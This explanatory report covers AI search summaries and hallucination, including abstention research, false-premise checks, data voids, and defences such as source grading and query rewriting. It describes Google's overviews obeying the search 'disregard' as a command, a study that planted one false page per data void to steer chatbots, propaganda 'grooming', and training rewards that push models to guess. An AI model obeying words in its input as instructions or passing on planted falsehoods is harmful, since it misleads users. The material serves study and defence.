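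Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks the model a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the refusal, so the model answers, but it declines when asked about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

When a model recognises a name but lacks the answer, the "known" signal can switch off the refusal by mistake, as Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) explains. In Anthropic's example, the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When asked for one of his papers, it named a famous one that he had not written.

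This matters for unusual queries because many of them are strange questions about familiar things. The names of the two Correa footballers, for example, may each have set off a strong "known" signal, and "Eat the biggest chalupa first" contains only ordinary words. Nobody has published a trace of either error, so the mechanism is only a plausible explanation. An unfamiliar name doesn't reliably produce a refusal either. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. One said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

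### Whether better scoring would be enough

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on scoring. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when its output is no longer factual. On their account, it has no way to withhold an answer, and any "I don't know" it produces is another learned pattern. Their solution is an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

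Familiar text is not necessarily true, but a language model can still learn to write "I don't know" at useful moments, because that is a valid continuation of a text. GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini by abstaining more, and its accuracy was fewer than five percentage points lower. An external checker needs a database that covers the question, and there usually isn't one for an unusual query.

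A more serious objection is that a model may not be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates this ability, called discrimination, from calibration. Suppose a model is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, it would have to abstain on every question and lose all its right answers.

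Real models fall somewhere in between. One measure of discrimination is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that assigned confidence at random would score 0.5, and one that discriminated perfectly would score 1. Yona and colleagues found that published results on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that scored 0.71 and answered 25% of questions wrongly. It had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With a score of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

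If Yona and colleagues are right, changing the scores mostly changes where a model stops answering and does not make it better at recognizing what it does not know. The change can still be worth making, since a false answer about medicine may do far more harm than a missing one. But they would rather have models give uncertain answers with an honest warning, so that correct answers are not withheld. They acknowledge the opposing view that better methods could extract a clearer signal of truth from the model, though they doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact.

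Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* also raises a commercial objection. It accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would make the user experience worse. This is less of a problem for a search engine than for a chatbot, because a search engine can leave out the summary and still show the links.

### How much guessing remains in 2026

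Training a model to admit ignorance takes more than collecting examples of people saying "I don't know". Yona and colleagues point out that the right response depends on what the particular model knows, which changes as training continues. An example that teaches a model to say it doesn't know a fact it has learned makes its stated confidence less accurate. Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Santosh Vempala, who wrote that paper with Kalai, said in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences.

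By mid-2026, models from different developers varied widely in how often they guessed. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed June rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. High accuracy did not always come with a low rate of guessing. GPT-5.5 had set a record for accuracy on the benchmark at 57%, according to Live in the Future. Combined with its 86% rate, this implies that it answered roughly 37% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 6%.

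The best result by November was much lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the unreleased Google model had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had updated the benchmark since June, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. If the rate is still defined the same way, a model with 4.2% hallucination and 45% accuracy would give only two or three wrong answers per 100 questions.

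This large reduction in guessing shows that a model can abstain on most of what it doesn't know while still answering many hard questions. It does not refute Yona and colleagues, because the rate leaves out right answers that the model withheld. Someone choosing a model for search would need to see how many right answers it gives at several error rates. They would also need to repeat the test with retrieved pages in the input, because even wrong pages can raise a model's confidence.

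## Deciding whether a query should get an AI answer

A search engine can avoid showing a false summary by showing no summary. Users lose little because the ordinary links are still on the page, and this works whether the error would have come from the model or its sources. But it also withholds the correct summaries the model would have written for the same queries. The operator therefore has to predict which queries will produce false summaries, often from a few words and a list of results.

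The system can also show a summary that corrects a false assumption in the question or states that nobody knows the answer. A string of random letters contains no assumption to correct, so the usual notice that no pages match is enough.

### Why models accept a false premise

In April 2025 people discovered that Google would explain any sentence as a familiar saying if they typed it in followed by the word "meaning". Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025) described the best-known example, in which a Bluesky user made up the phrase "you can't lick a badger twice" and searched for it. The AI overview said it meant that you can't trick someone a second time.

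Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025) quotes Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, who attributed such answers to next-word prediction and a tendency to please people. As with the chalupa saying, the query's wording called for an explanation. The content may have come from a real saying, "fool me once, shame on you".

A model that accepts the premise of every question is usually right to do so. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found a false premise in about 13 of the 100 questions it labelled from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

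When Android Authority's writer searched for some invented idioms, Google's results page explained each one, even though the same page carried a warning that there were no results for the exact words. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* shows that the overview for "milk the thunder meaning" instead cited an article that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned the invented phrase. A later search for the same words brought up entirely different sources.

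Google replied that for nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available and sometimes show an overview "in an effort to provide helpful context". Telling users that nobody seems to use the phrase would have been the most helpful context. Google also said it had rolled out improvements to limit overviews in data voids.

A commenter on Slashdot made a better defence, arguing that someone who asks what a meaningless phrase means is in effect asking what it could sensibly mean, and that the badger answer is a sensible guess. That would be fair if the overview had presented its answer as a guess, but Engadget pointed out that it treated the phrase as an established idiom.

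### The word "disregard"

On 22 May 2026, a one-word search for "disregard" spread on social media. AI Overviews had treated the word as an instruction. Android Authority found the same problem with "start", "finished" and "forget", among other words, and adding "definition" to the search did not help. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reports that searching for "disregard" returned "Understood. Message disregarded", followed by a large blank space that pushed a Merriam-Webster definition down the page. Google told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the redesigned search box it had announced three days earlier.

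Liz Reid explained the cause on a podcast in June, when the host asked about "ignore", another of the affected words. Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, according to PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers*, and one of the new words clashed with a term that the model treated as an instruction. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said. She added that Google had since fixed the bug.

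On this account, the failure came from a decision to show AI answers for more queries. Google already had a dictionary box for searches of a single dictionary word. The box only looks words up, so it cannot follow them as instructions, and sending these searches there would have been a simple safeguard.

Reid also said that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before launch, and that the "ignore" bug did little harm by comparison. Dividing up testing this way is sensible, but it means that odd queries that seem harmless are tested less.

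### Detecting queries that need a different response

One option is a classifier, a model trained on labelled queries to estimate how likely a new query is to be nonsensical, have a false premise or have no answer. It is fast and can run before the search. It should do well on random letters, which don't resemble any language. The badger phrase is much harder because it is grammatical and sounds like a proverb, so a classifier given only the query would need information about which sayings exist.

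The search results can supply that knowledge. If someone asks what a phrase means and no page contains it, the phrase is probably invented. This test would be useless for a long question about a sick dog, because almost no long question appears word for word on a web page. It can also fail when the user has misremembered a real saying, in which case the search engine should suggest the correct wording.

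The system can also check the premise before answering. It turns "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" into the statement "Ukraine bombed the monastery", looks for evidence, and either answers the question or corrects the premise. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of this method, which rejected nearly all false premises but also many true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false premises in questions about cancer, but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 94% of the false premises and accepted 76% of the true ones.

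The researchers concluded that the checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot verify. Letting Gemini reason before it judged the cancer premises strengthened this tendency. With both reasoning and web search, it accepted only 21% of the true premises.

More searching does not always help either. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) studied questions that had unknown answers, false premises or missing details. In one example, a model without search declined to answer, while a model with search kept searching, which added cost and could end in a wrong answer. A search for something that does not exist can still return text about something similar, as the search for "milk the thunder" did.

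The system can also use the model's confidence, estimated from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer or from whether repeated answers agree. The model's internal activity may reveal more than its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that when a problem has no solution, the internal activity of large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reflects this even though the models often fail to say so. An operator with access to the model's internal activity could try to detect that signal. None of these signals separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the operator has to choose how many right answers to withhold in order to block wrong ones.

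### What a threshold costs

Two measures describe the choice. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers shown / all queries

selective risk = wrong answers shown / answers shown

Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 queries and gets 78 right and 22 wrong. The system shows a draft only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. With these invented but plausible figures, the results might be:

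| Threshold | Coverage | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78 | 22 | 22% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 75 | 13 | 15% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 65 | 5 | 7% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | 39 |

A threshold of 0.5 is worth using because it removes nine wrong answers and only three right ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes four more wrong answers but also 26 more right ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This could easily be true for a question about drug doses but is unlikely to be true for one about an invented proverb, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for every topic.

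The same arithmetic shows why premise checking can have drawbacks. Suppose that 13 of 100 queries have a false premise, that each query has one premise to check, and that the model would answer the 87 sound queries correctly and the other 13 wrongly. Without a check, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 13%.

If the checker performs as Gemini did on the database questions, it blocks about 12 of the 13 wrong answers and about 21 right ones. Coverage falls to 67% and selective risk to about 1%. If it performs as Gemini did on the cancer questions, it still blocks about 12 wrong answers, but it also blocks 60 right ones.

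Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by scoring the answers themselves. When they weighted the scores on the assumption that 13% of questions have false premises, simply answering the question scored higher than every method that looked for false premises.

The result depends heavily on the 13%, which comes from a sample of 100, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine, where users know less. At the error rates from the database questions, the checker stops more wrong answers than right ones once about 20% of queries have a false premise. At the error rates from the cancer questions, that threshold is about 42%. Premises are therefore better checked only when something else looks suspicious, such as an exact phrase with no matches or a "why did" question about an event that few pages mention.

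The system should correct a user's premise only when it has positive evidence that the premise is false. When the checker has merely failed to find support, leaving out the summary is safer. If the premise is in fact true, the user loses a good answer but still has the links, whereas a correction would have told them that a true statement is false.

### How well models abstain

Early benchmarks covered only parts of this problem. CREPE (2023) used questions from a Reddit forum, a quarter of which had false premises. FreshQA used questions about facts that change over time.

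*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others depend on opinion, recent events or details the user left out, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

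Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Their usual mistake was answering when they should have abstained, the opposite of the mistake Wang and colleagues' premise checkers made.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting a model reason for longer generally made its answers more accurate but its abstention worse. The intermediate steps often included doubts, but the models still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing details.

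Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models answer when they should abstain because training that rewards correct final answers encourages guessing, as scoring by accuracy alone does. When they examined an open model after each stage of its training, it abstained less often after the stage that used such rewards. Instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many more wrongful refusals, so they are worth trying, though the researchers doubt that instructions can solve the underlying problem.

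These results come from older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models guess much less on obscure facts, but the test that showed this used only questions that have answers, so it does not show what the models do when there is none. In AbstentionBench, the correct response to questions about events after a model's training is also to abstain. A search engine can look those events up, so an operator using the benchmark should leave those questions out.

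Newer tests suggest that models still have difficulty with false premises. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that simply answered the question rarely rejected a false premise. Search engines also accept photographs, and *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark covering 13 subtypes of false premise for models that read images as well as text. The models did poorly on it, although training on such questions improved their results significantly.

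### Summaries, chatbots and links compared

A benchmark cannot show whether users would be better off with only the links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) comes closer to showing this. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

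In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 responses, or about 7%. Ordinary search results failed to do so on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%. The 62 AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary results, although they still debunked most of the stories.

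AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries did not debunk the stories. Showing fewer summaries evidently did not limit them to questions that were safe to answer.

The comparison with links is rough. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link and several false ones passed, even though a user might never open the good one. The chatbot figure is also generous, because it leaves out muddled answers. For example, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

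Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had useful context and links, and that the queries were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Rare queries are where these systems most need testing, though the second objection would matter if NPR had been estimating the error rate of all summaries. NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of the stories in the questions, an advantage that many unusual queries lack. Abu-Fadel cites research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others.

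After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Repeating the same 30 questions now would therefore be a poor test of how either system handles a new falsehood.

### Whether to answer everything

In 2024 Google said it had become better at withholding overviews for nonsensical queries, but in October 2026 Schwartz still found overviews for queries that matched no page. One was the reply about random keyboard input. Some part of the system had evidently recognised that input as nonsense, but Google used this to change the summary rather than withhold it.

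That reply is harmless and arguably friendlier than a blank page. Schwartz sees it as part of a broader aim to answer every query, however specific, and objects that AI rarely admits ignorance, even when that would be better.

There is a good case for trying to answer unusual queries, because ordinary links often serve the people who ask them poorly. In NPR's test, 15% of result pages offered only false information, and removing the summary from such a page does not protect anyone who reads the links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR about cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and explained it in English. A system that abstained whenever there were few English sources would have missed that article.

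But in the same test, the summaries failed more often than the links below them. The chatbots' results show that AI can do better than links on such questions, but they don't justify showing a weaker summary by default. Until a search engine's own summaries do better than its links on rare queries, it should withhold the summaries it has little evidence for.

Some of the gap may come from how carefully the system checks its sources. Caulfield finds that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if he asks it to look at the evidence and sources a second time. A search engine could do this automatically for the small share of queries that look suspicious, where a slower answer would be acceptable. For the badger phrase, one careful check of the results would have been enough to reply that no page contains the saying, and that someone who used it might mean that you can't fool the same person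 twice.

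## Searching where little reliable material exists

The model writes its summary from the pages that the search returns. For an unusual query, all of those pages may be bad, and an ordinary search gives no sign of this. The researcher danah boyd, who helped develop the idea of data voids, recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) that when she began studying them in 2016, search engines never indicated that there was too little information; their designers had built them to return something.

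### Why a bad page can rank first

Many RAG systems search with a dense retriever, a program that turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores each passage d against the query q, often with this formula:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A score near 1 means the two texts are very similar, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The system sorts the passages by score and gives the model the top few. If the number is fixed at five, the model gets five passages even when all of them are poor.

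Suppose someone asks how much sand to add to bread dough, and these are the six closest passages (the scores are invented):

| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Satirical article in which bakers recommend two spoonfuls of sand per loaf | 0.88 |
| Forum post that repeats the joke | 0.83 |
| Guide to how much sand to add to concrete | 0.64 |
| Bread recipe | 0.61 |
| Guide to kneading dough | 0.57 |
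| Dentist's page on how grit in flour damages teeth | 0.49 |

The model receives the first five passages, which don't include the dentist's page, the only one with a reason not to add sand. Two of the five give the same quantity, and the other three don't mention eating sand.

A minimum score cannot remove the jokes and keep the dentist's page, because the jokes are more relevant to the question. A cutoff of 0.6 removes only the kneading guide, and a cutoff of 0.7 leaves only the two jokes. A cutoff of 0.9 removes everything, but it would also block many ordinary questions whose best pages score 0.8. A cutoff is still useful for queries made of random letters, where even the best passage might score only 0.2.

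The dentist's page scores badly partly because it uses the words "grit" and "flour" where the query has "sand" and "dough". In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that retrievers favour passages that use a query's exact words. One retriever, for example, failed to match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes". Retrievers also favour passages that are short, mention the query's subject early, or repeat its name.

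The researchers combined these preferences in 250 pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage repeated the subject's name but did not contain the answer, while the other had the answer in the middle of eight sentences about something else. Eight retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. The test was deliberately harsh, since few real pages bury an answer like that, and commercial search engines also use signals such as a site's reputation. But a joke or hoax written in the same odd words as a query has a similar advantage.

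Fayyaz and colleagues also added a false answer to the repetitive passage. The retrievers ranked this passage above the one with the true answer every time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models answered less accurately when given it than when given no document.

### Five kinds of data void

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes three kinds, and the expanded 2019 version describes five.

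The first kind appears when news breaks. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, while little reliable reporting was available, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa", a left-wing movement. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search pages cut off the attribution, leaving "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". A short extract passed to a language model can lose an attribution in the same way.

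Manipulators can also create a void by coining a term, publishing pages about it and encouraging people to look it up. Nieman Lab (2019) gives the example of "sandy hook crisis actors", a search term based on the false claim that people at a school shooting were actors.

Voids also form around outdated terms, because writers usually stop using a term before searchers do. As activists and institutions wrote less about "social justice", hostile pages about "social justice warriors" made up more of the search results.

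Fragmented concepts are subjects that different groups describe in different words. For example, during a scandal in 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate sets of pages with different political slants.

The last kind is the problematic query, such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Historians have written a great deal about the Holocaust but comparatively little that answers a question worded that way, so deniers' pages once ranked well for the query.

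On an ordinary results page, a user can see that the links are an odd mix of blogs and forums. An AI search summary turns the same pages into a few confidently worded paragraphs, which makes the lack of reliable sources harder to notice.

### One planted page in each of 56 voids

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how little it takes to fill a data void. They drafted 90 harmless false claims across the five kinds and kept 56. They checked that a web-searching model found little or nothing about each claim and published one page per claim.

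The team then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 responses. Each question included the claim's key words, as if the user had already heard about it. For example, one question was why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red.

Before publishing the pages, the researchers tried 23 of the questions on ChatGPT. Its answers denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to real concepts in the other six. Three of those six answers included unsupported statements. Without the planted pages, the model would therefore have rejected the claim in most cases.

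Twenty-five days after publication, the planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. In 144 of these, the response used the page's content and linked to it. Five used the content without a link, and seven only listed the page as a source. The outcomes for individual pages add up as follows:

| Kind of void | Example of a planted claim | Responses in which the page appeared |
|---|---|---|
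| Breaking news | Small aircraft at an airshow are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| New term | "Ghost Equity Clauses" make promises of startup shares disappear | 33 of 99 (33%) |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, now protect pregnant women's emotional security | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Fragmented concept | "Dual-proof login" replaces the usual name for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) |
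| Problematic query | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) |

Guerra and colleagues adjusted for differences in the mix of websites between the kinds, and for other factors. The odds that a breaking-news page appeared (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not) were still about 3.6 times the average for the five kinds. For problematic queries, the odds were about 0.3 times the average. The researchers suggest that search systems favour recent pages about real events, and that loaded questions may make models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

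The visibility of the website mattered most. Pages on an established site, more than six years old, appeared in 56% of responses. Pages on new sites that Google had indexed appeared in 29%, and pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never appeared. Excluding this last group raises the overall rate to 42.3%.

The user's tone and choice of model had much less influence. Planted pages appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. Gemini showed the pages in 33% of its responses, and the other two systems in 30% each. The study was large enough to rule out tone or choice of model doubling or halving the odds of a planted page appearing, but not smaller effects.

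The systems had similar averages but differed widely by type of site. On the established site, planted pages appeared in 78% of Gemini's responses, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. On new, indexed sites, the order was reversed, with 14% for Gemini, 30% for Sonar Pro and 43% for ChatGPT. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that a site's visibility had the same effect on every system, so they could not use it to test this pattern. If the pattern is real, systems differ in which sites can mislead them, and an operator would need to test each type of site separately.

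The 31% includes responses that cited the planted page while doubting it, so it is not a rate of false answers. It also applies only to voids that researchers deliberately created and to users who already knew the right words. The study did not compare these voids with well-covered topics, so it cannot show how much the lack of competing pages contributed. It tested chatbots rather than AI Overviews, and newer models have since replaced some of those it tested. However, it used only one page per void, so it may understate what a coordinated campaign could do.

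### Whether propaganda floods the web or fills gaps

A false page can fill a gap in reliable coverage even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin stories in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It called the network's tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in models' training data or search results.

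For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeating the questions in two countries. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda links to support a false claim.

Every Pravda citation came from a narrow question, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce citations for all kinds of questions, so they attribute these citations mainly to data voids. They think the network is unlikely to be targeting those voids deliberately, because it republishes stories whether or not Western media have covered the same subject,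 but they can't rule it out.

Lawfare instead argues that some chatbot failures result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

The two explanations are compatible. A network that republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them, and its pages will be cited mainly where there are no better sources. The pattern of citations is therefore better evidence of where flooding works than of what the publisher intended.

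Data voids also do not explain the whole result. About 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, which never cited a Pravda site. Gemini may have taken those claims from other pages or from what it learned in training, in which case removing the Pravda network from the search results would not have been enough to prevent them. The study was small, and all four models are now old.

### Grading pages and searching again

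A system can grade the pages it finds and search again if they are poor. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to judge, as it wrote, whether it needed to search, whether each passage was relevant and whether the passage supported its answer. Corrective RAG (2024) used a small separate model as the grader. If at least one page scored well, the system kept the useful parts. If all scored badly, it discarded them and searched the web. If the grades were unclear, it kept the useful parts and also searched the web.

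Newer systems leave more of these decisions to the main model. Search-R1 (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search again, rewarding it for correct final answers. Commercial chatbots now also search repeatedly. In logs from autumn 2025, Guerra and colleagues saw ChatGPT send several batches of searches for one question, read only a small share of the links it found, and cite even fewer.

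Repeated searching helps when a good page exists but the first search used the wrong words. "Dropsy", for instance, is an old name for oedema, and a second search with the modern name would find much better pages. In a true data void there is no good page to find, and each new search gives the grader another chance to accept a bad one. Suppose each search returns five new bad pages and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of such pages. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad page is:

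1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% after one search

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79% after three searches

A grader that checks only relevance would do worse, because it would immediately accept the satirical article about sand. The system needs a limit on the number of searches and permission to finish without an answer. During training, developers should reward the model both for correct answers and for stopping when there is nothing good to find.

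### Rewriting the query

A system can also change the query before it searches. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on six retrievers. They measured how strongly each retriever preferred passages that were shorter, repeated the subject's name, matched the query's wording or gave the answer early. Simply asking a language model to reword the query reduced the measured bias by 54%, more than any of the other four methods.

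That figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers measured bias with a t-statistic:

t = average preference / (spread of preferences / √number of pairs)

If a retriever scores the favoured passage 0.05 higher on average across 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the t-statistic is about 7.1. If rewording the query doubles the standard deviation to 0.20, t falls to about 3.5, although the average preference has not changed. Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewording worked largely by making the scores more variable. It also failed when a passage combined several of the favoured features, as a page that fills a void may well do.

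Other methods have a language model write an imaginary page that would answer the query, then search for real pages that resemble it. They reduced the measured bias by only 20% to 30%, but they made the retrievers less dependent on the superficial features. With an unusual query, the risk is that the imaginary page is wrong and leads the search to an unreliable real page. An imaginary page about sand in bread might recommend a spoonful per loaf, and the search would then find the satire, the real page that most resembles it.

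Query fan-out can correct a query's odd wording or repeat it in every related search. If all five searches about "dual-proof login" keep that phrase, they may return the same planted page, and the system might then treat the page as well supported because all five found it. At least one search should use ordinary words, such as "logging in with two forms of proof", and at least one should drop the query's assumption. For example, searching for "Is it safe to eat sand?" would probably find the dentist's page or something better.

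The rewritten query can also change the subject. If a search for "ghost equity clauses" is shortened to "equity clauses", it would find reliable pages about startup shares, but none would show whether ghost equity clauses exist. The model could easily use those pages to write a plausible definition of the original term. To prevent this, the system can record which search found each page and require evidence for the unusual term itself before defining it.

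### Requiring independent sources

Requiring two independent sources for each claim would have blocked most answers that relied on the planted pages, since each void had only one planted page. Two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time, but if the second copied the first, both are wrong 10% of the time.

Counting websites is a poor way to check whether sources are independent. The Pravda network publishes the same stories on many sites, and the rocks joke appeared on more than one. Guerra and colleagues warn that defences that combine independent evidence may fail in data voids, because there are so few sources to compare.

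Requiring two sources also blocks true answers about obscure subjects. Golebiewski and boyd describe a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the first page of results came from services that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. A fact about the town might appear only on a county website, and the rule would suppress it. One compromise is to accept a single source when it is directly responsible for the fact, as a county is for its own records, and require two for everything else.

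### Detecting data voids

If the system can recognise a void, it can withhold the summary instead of trying to improve the search. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, studied how Google flagged voids in ordinary results. In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, they ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. About 1% returned a warning banner, almost always because Google had found no good match.

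Banners about unreliable results were much rarer. They appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. They stopped appearing in August 2024, although the average quality of the websites in the results had hardly changed. Even before then, they appeared inconsistently. When the researchers repeated some of these searches every few hours, about 3% of the queries with a banner no longer had one at the next search.

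Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the queries and results that had received the banner. The model identified 0.44% to 1.16% of all the results pages as low-quality voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A much simpler method, which averaged quality scores for the websites on each page, flagged a similar share. These rates are probably lower for ordinary searches, because the sample came from posts urging people to look something up, and such posts often lead to voids.

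The simple method takes little enough computation to run on every query, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing search engines' void warnings to the language models that use their results. However, a quality score for a whole website would miss a joke on a respectable site. A planted page also makes a void harder to detect, because a search that used to find nothing now finds a relevant, well-written page. The system should therefore check both the quality of the websites and how many independent pages discuss the specific claim.

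Breaking-news voids are recognisable because searches surge before reliable coverage appears. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) tracked voids by comparing Google search trends with news coverage and Wikipedia edits. A search engine can detect such a surge in its own logs and hold back summaries until several news organisations have reported the facts.

### Publishing pages to fill the gap

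Removing bad pages does not fill a void. Golebiewski and boyd argue that new bad pages will replace them unless someone publishes something better. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. After the murders, news coverage gave search engines better pages for that phrase, but white nationalists moved on to a new phrase.

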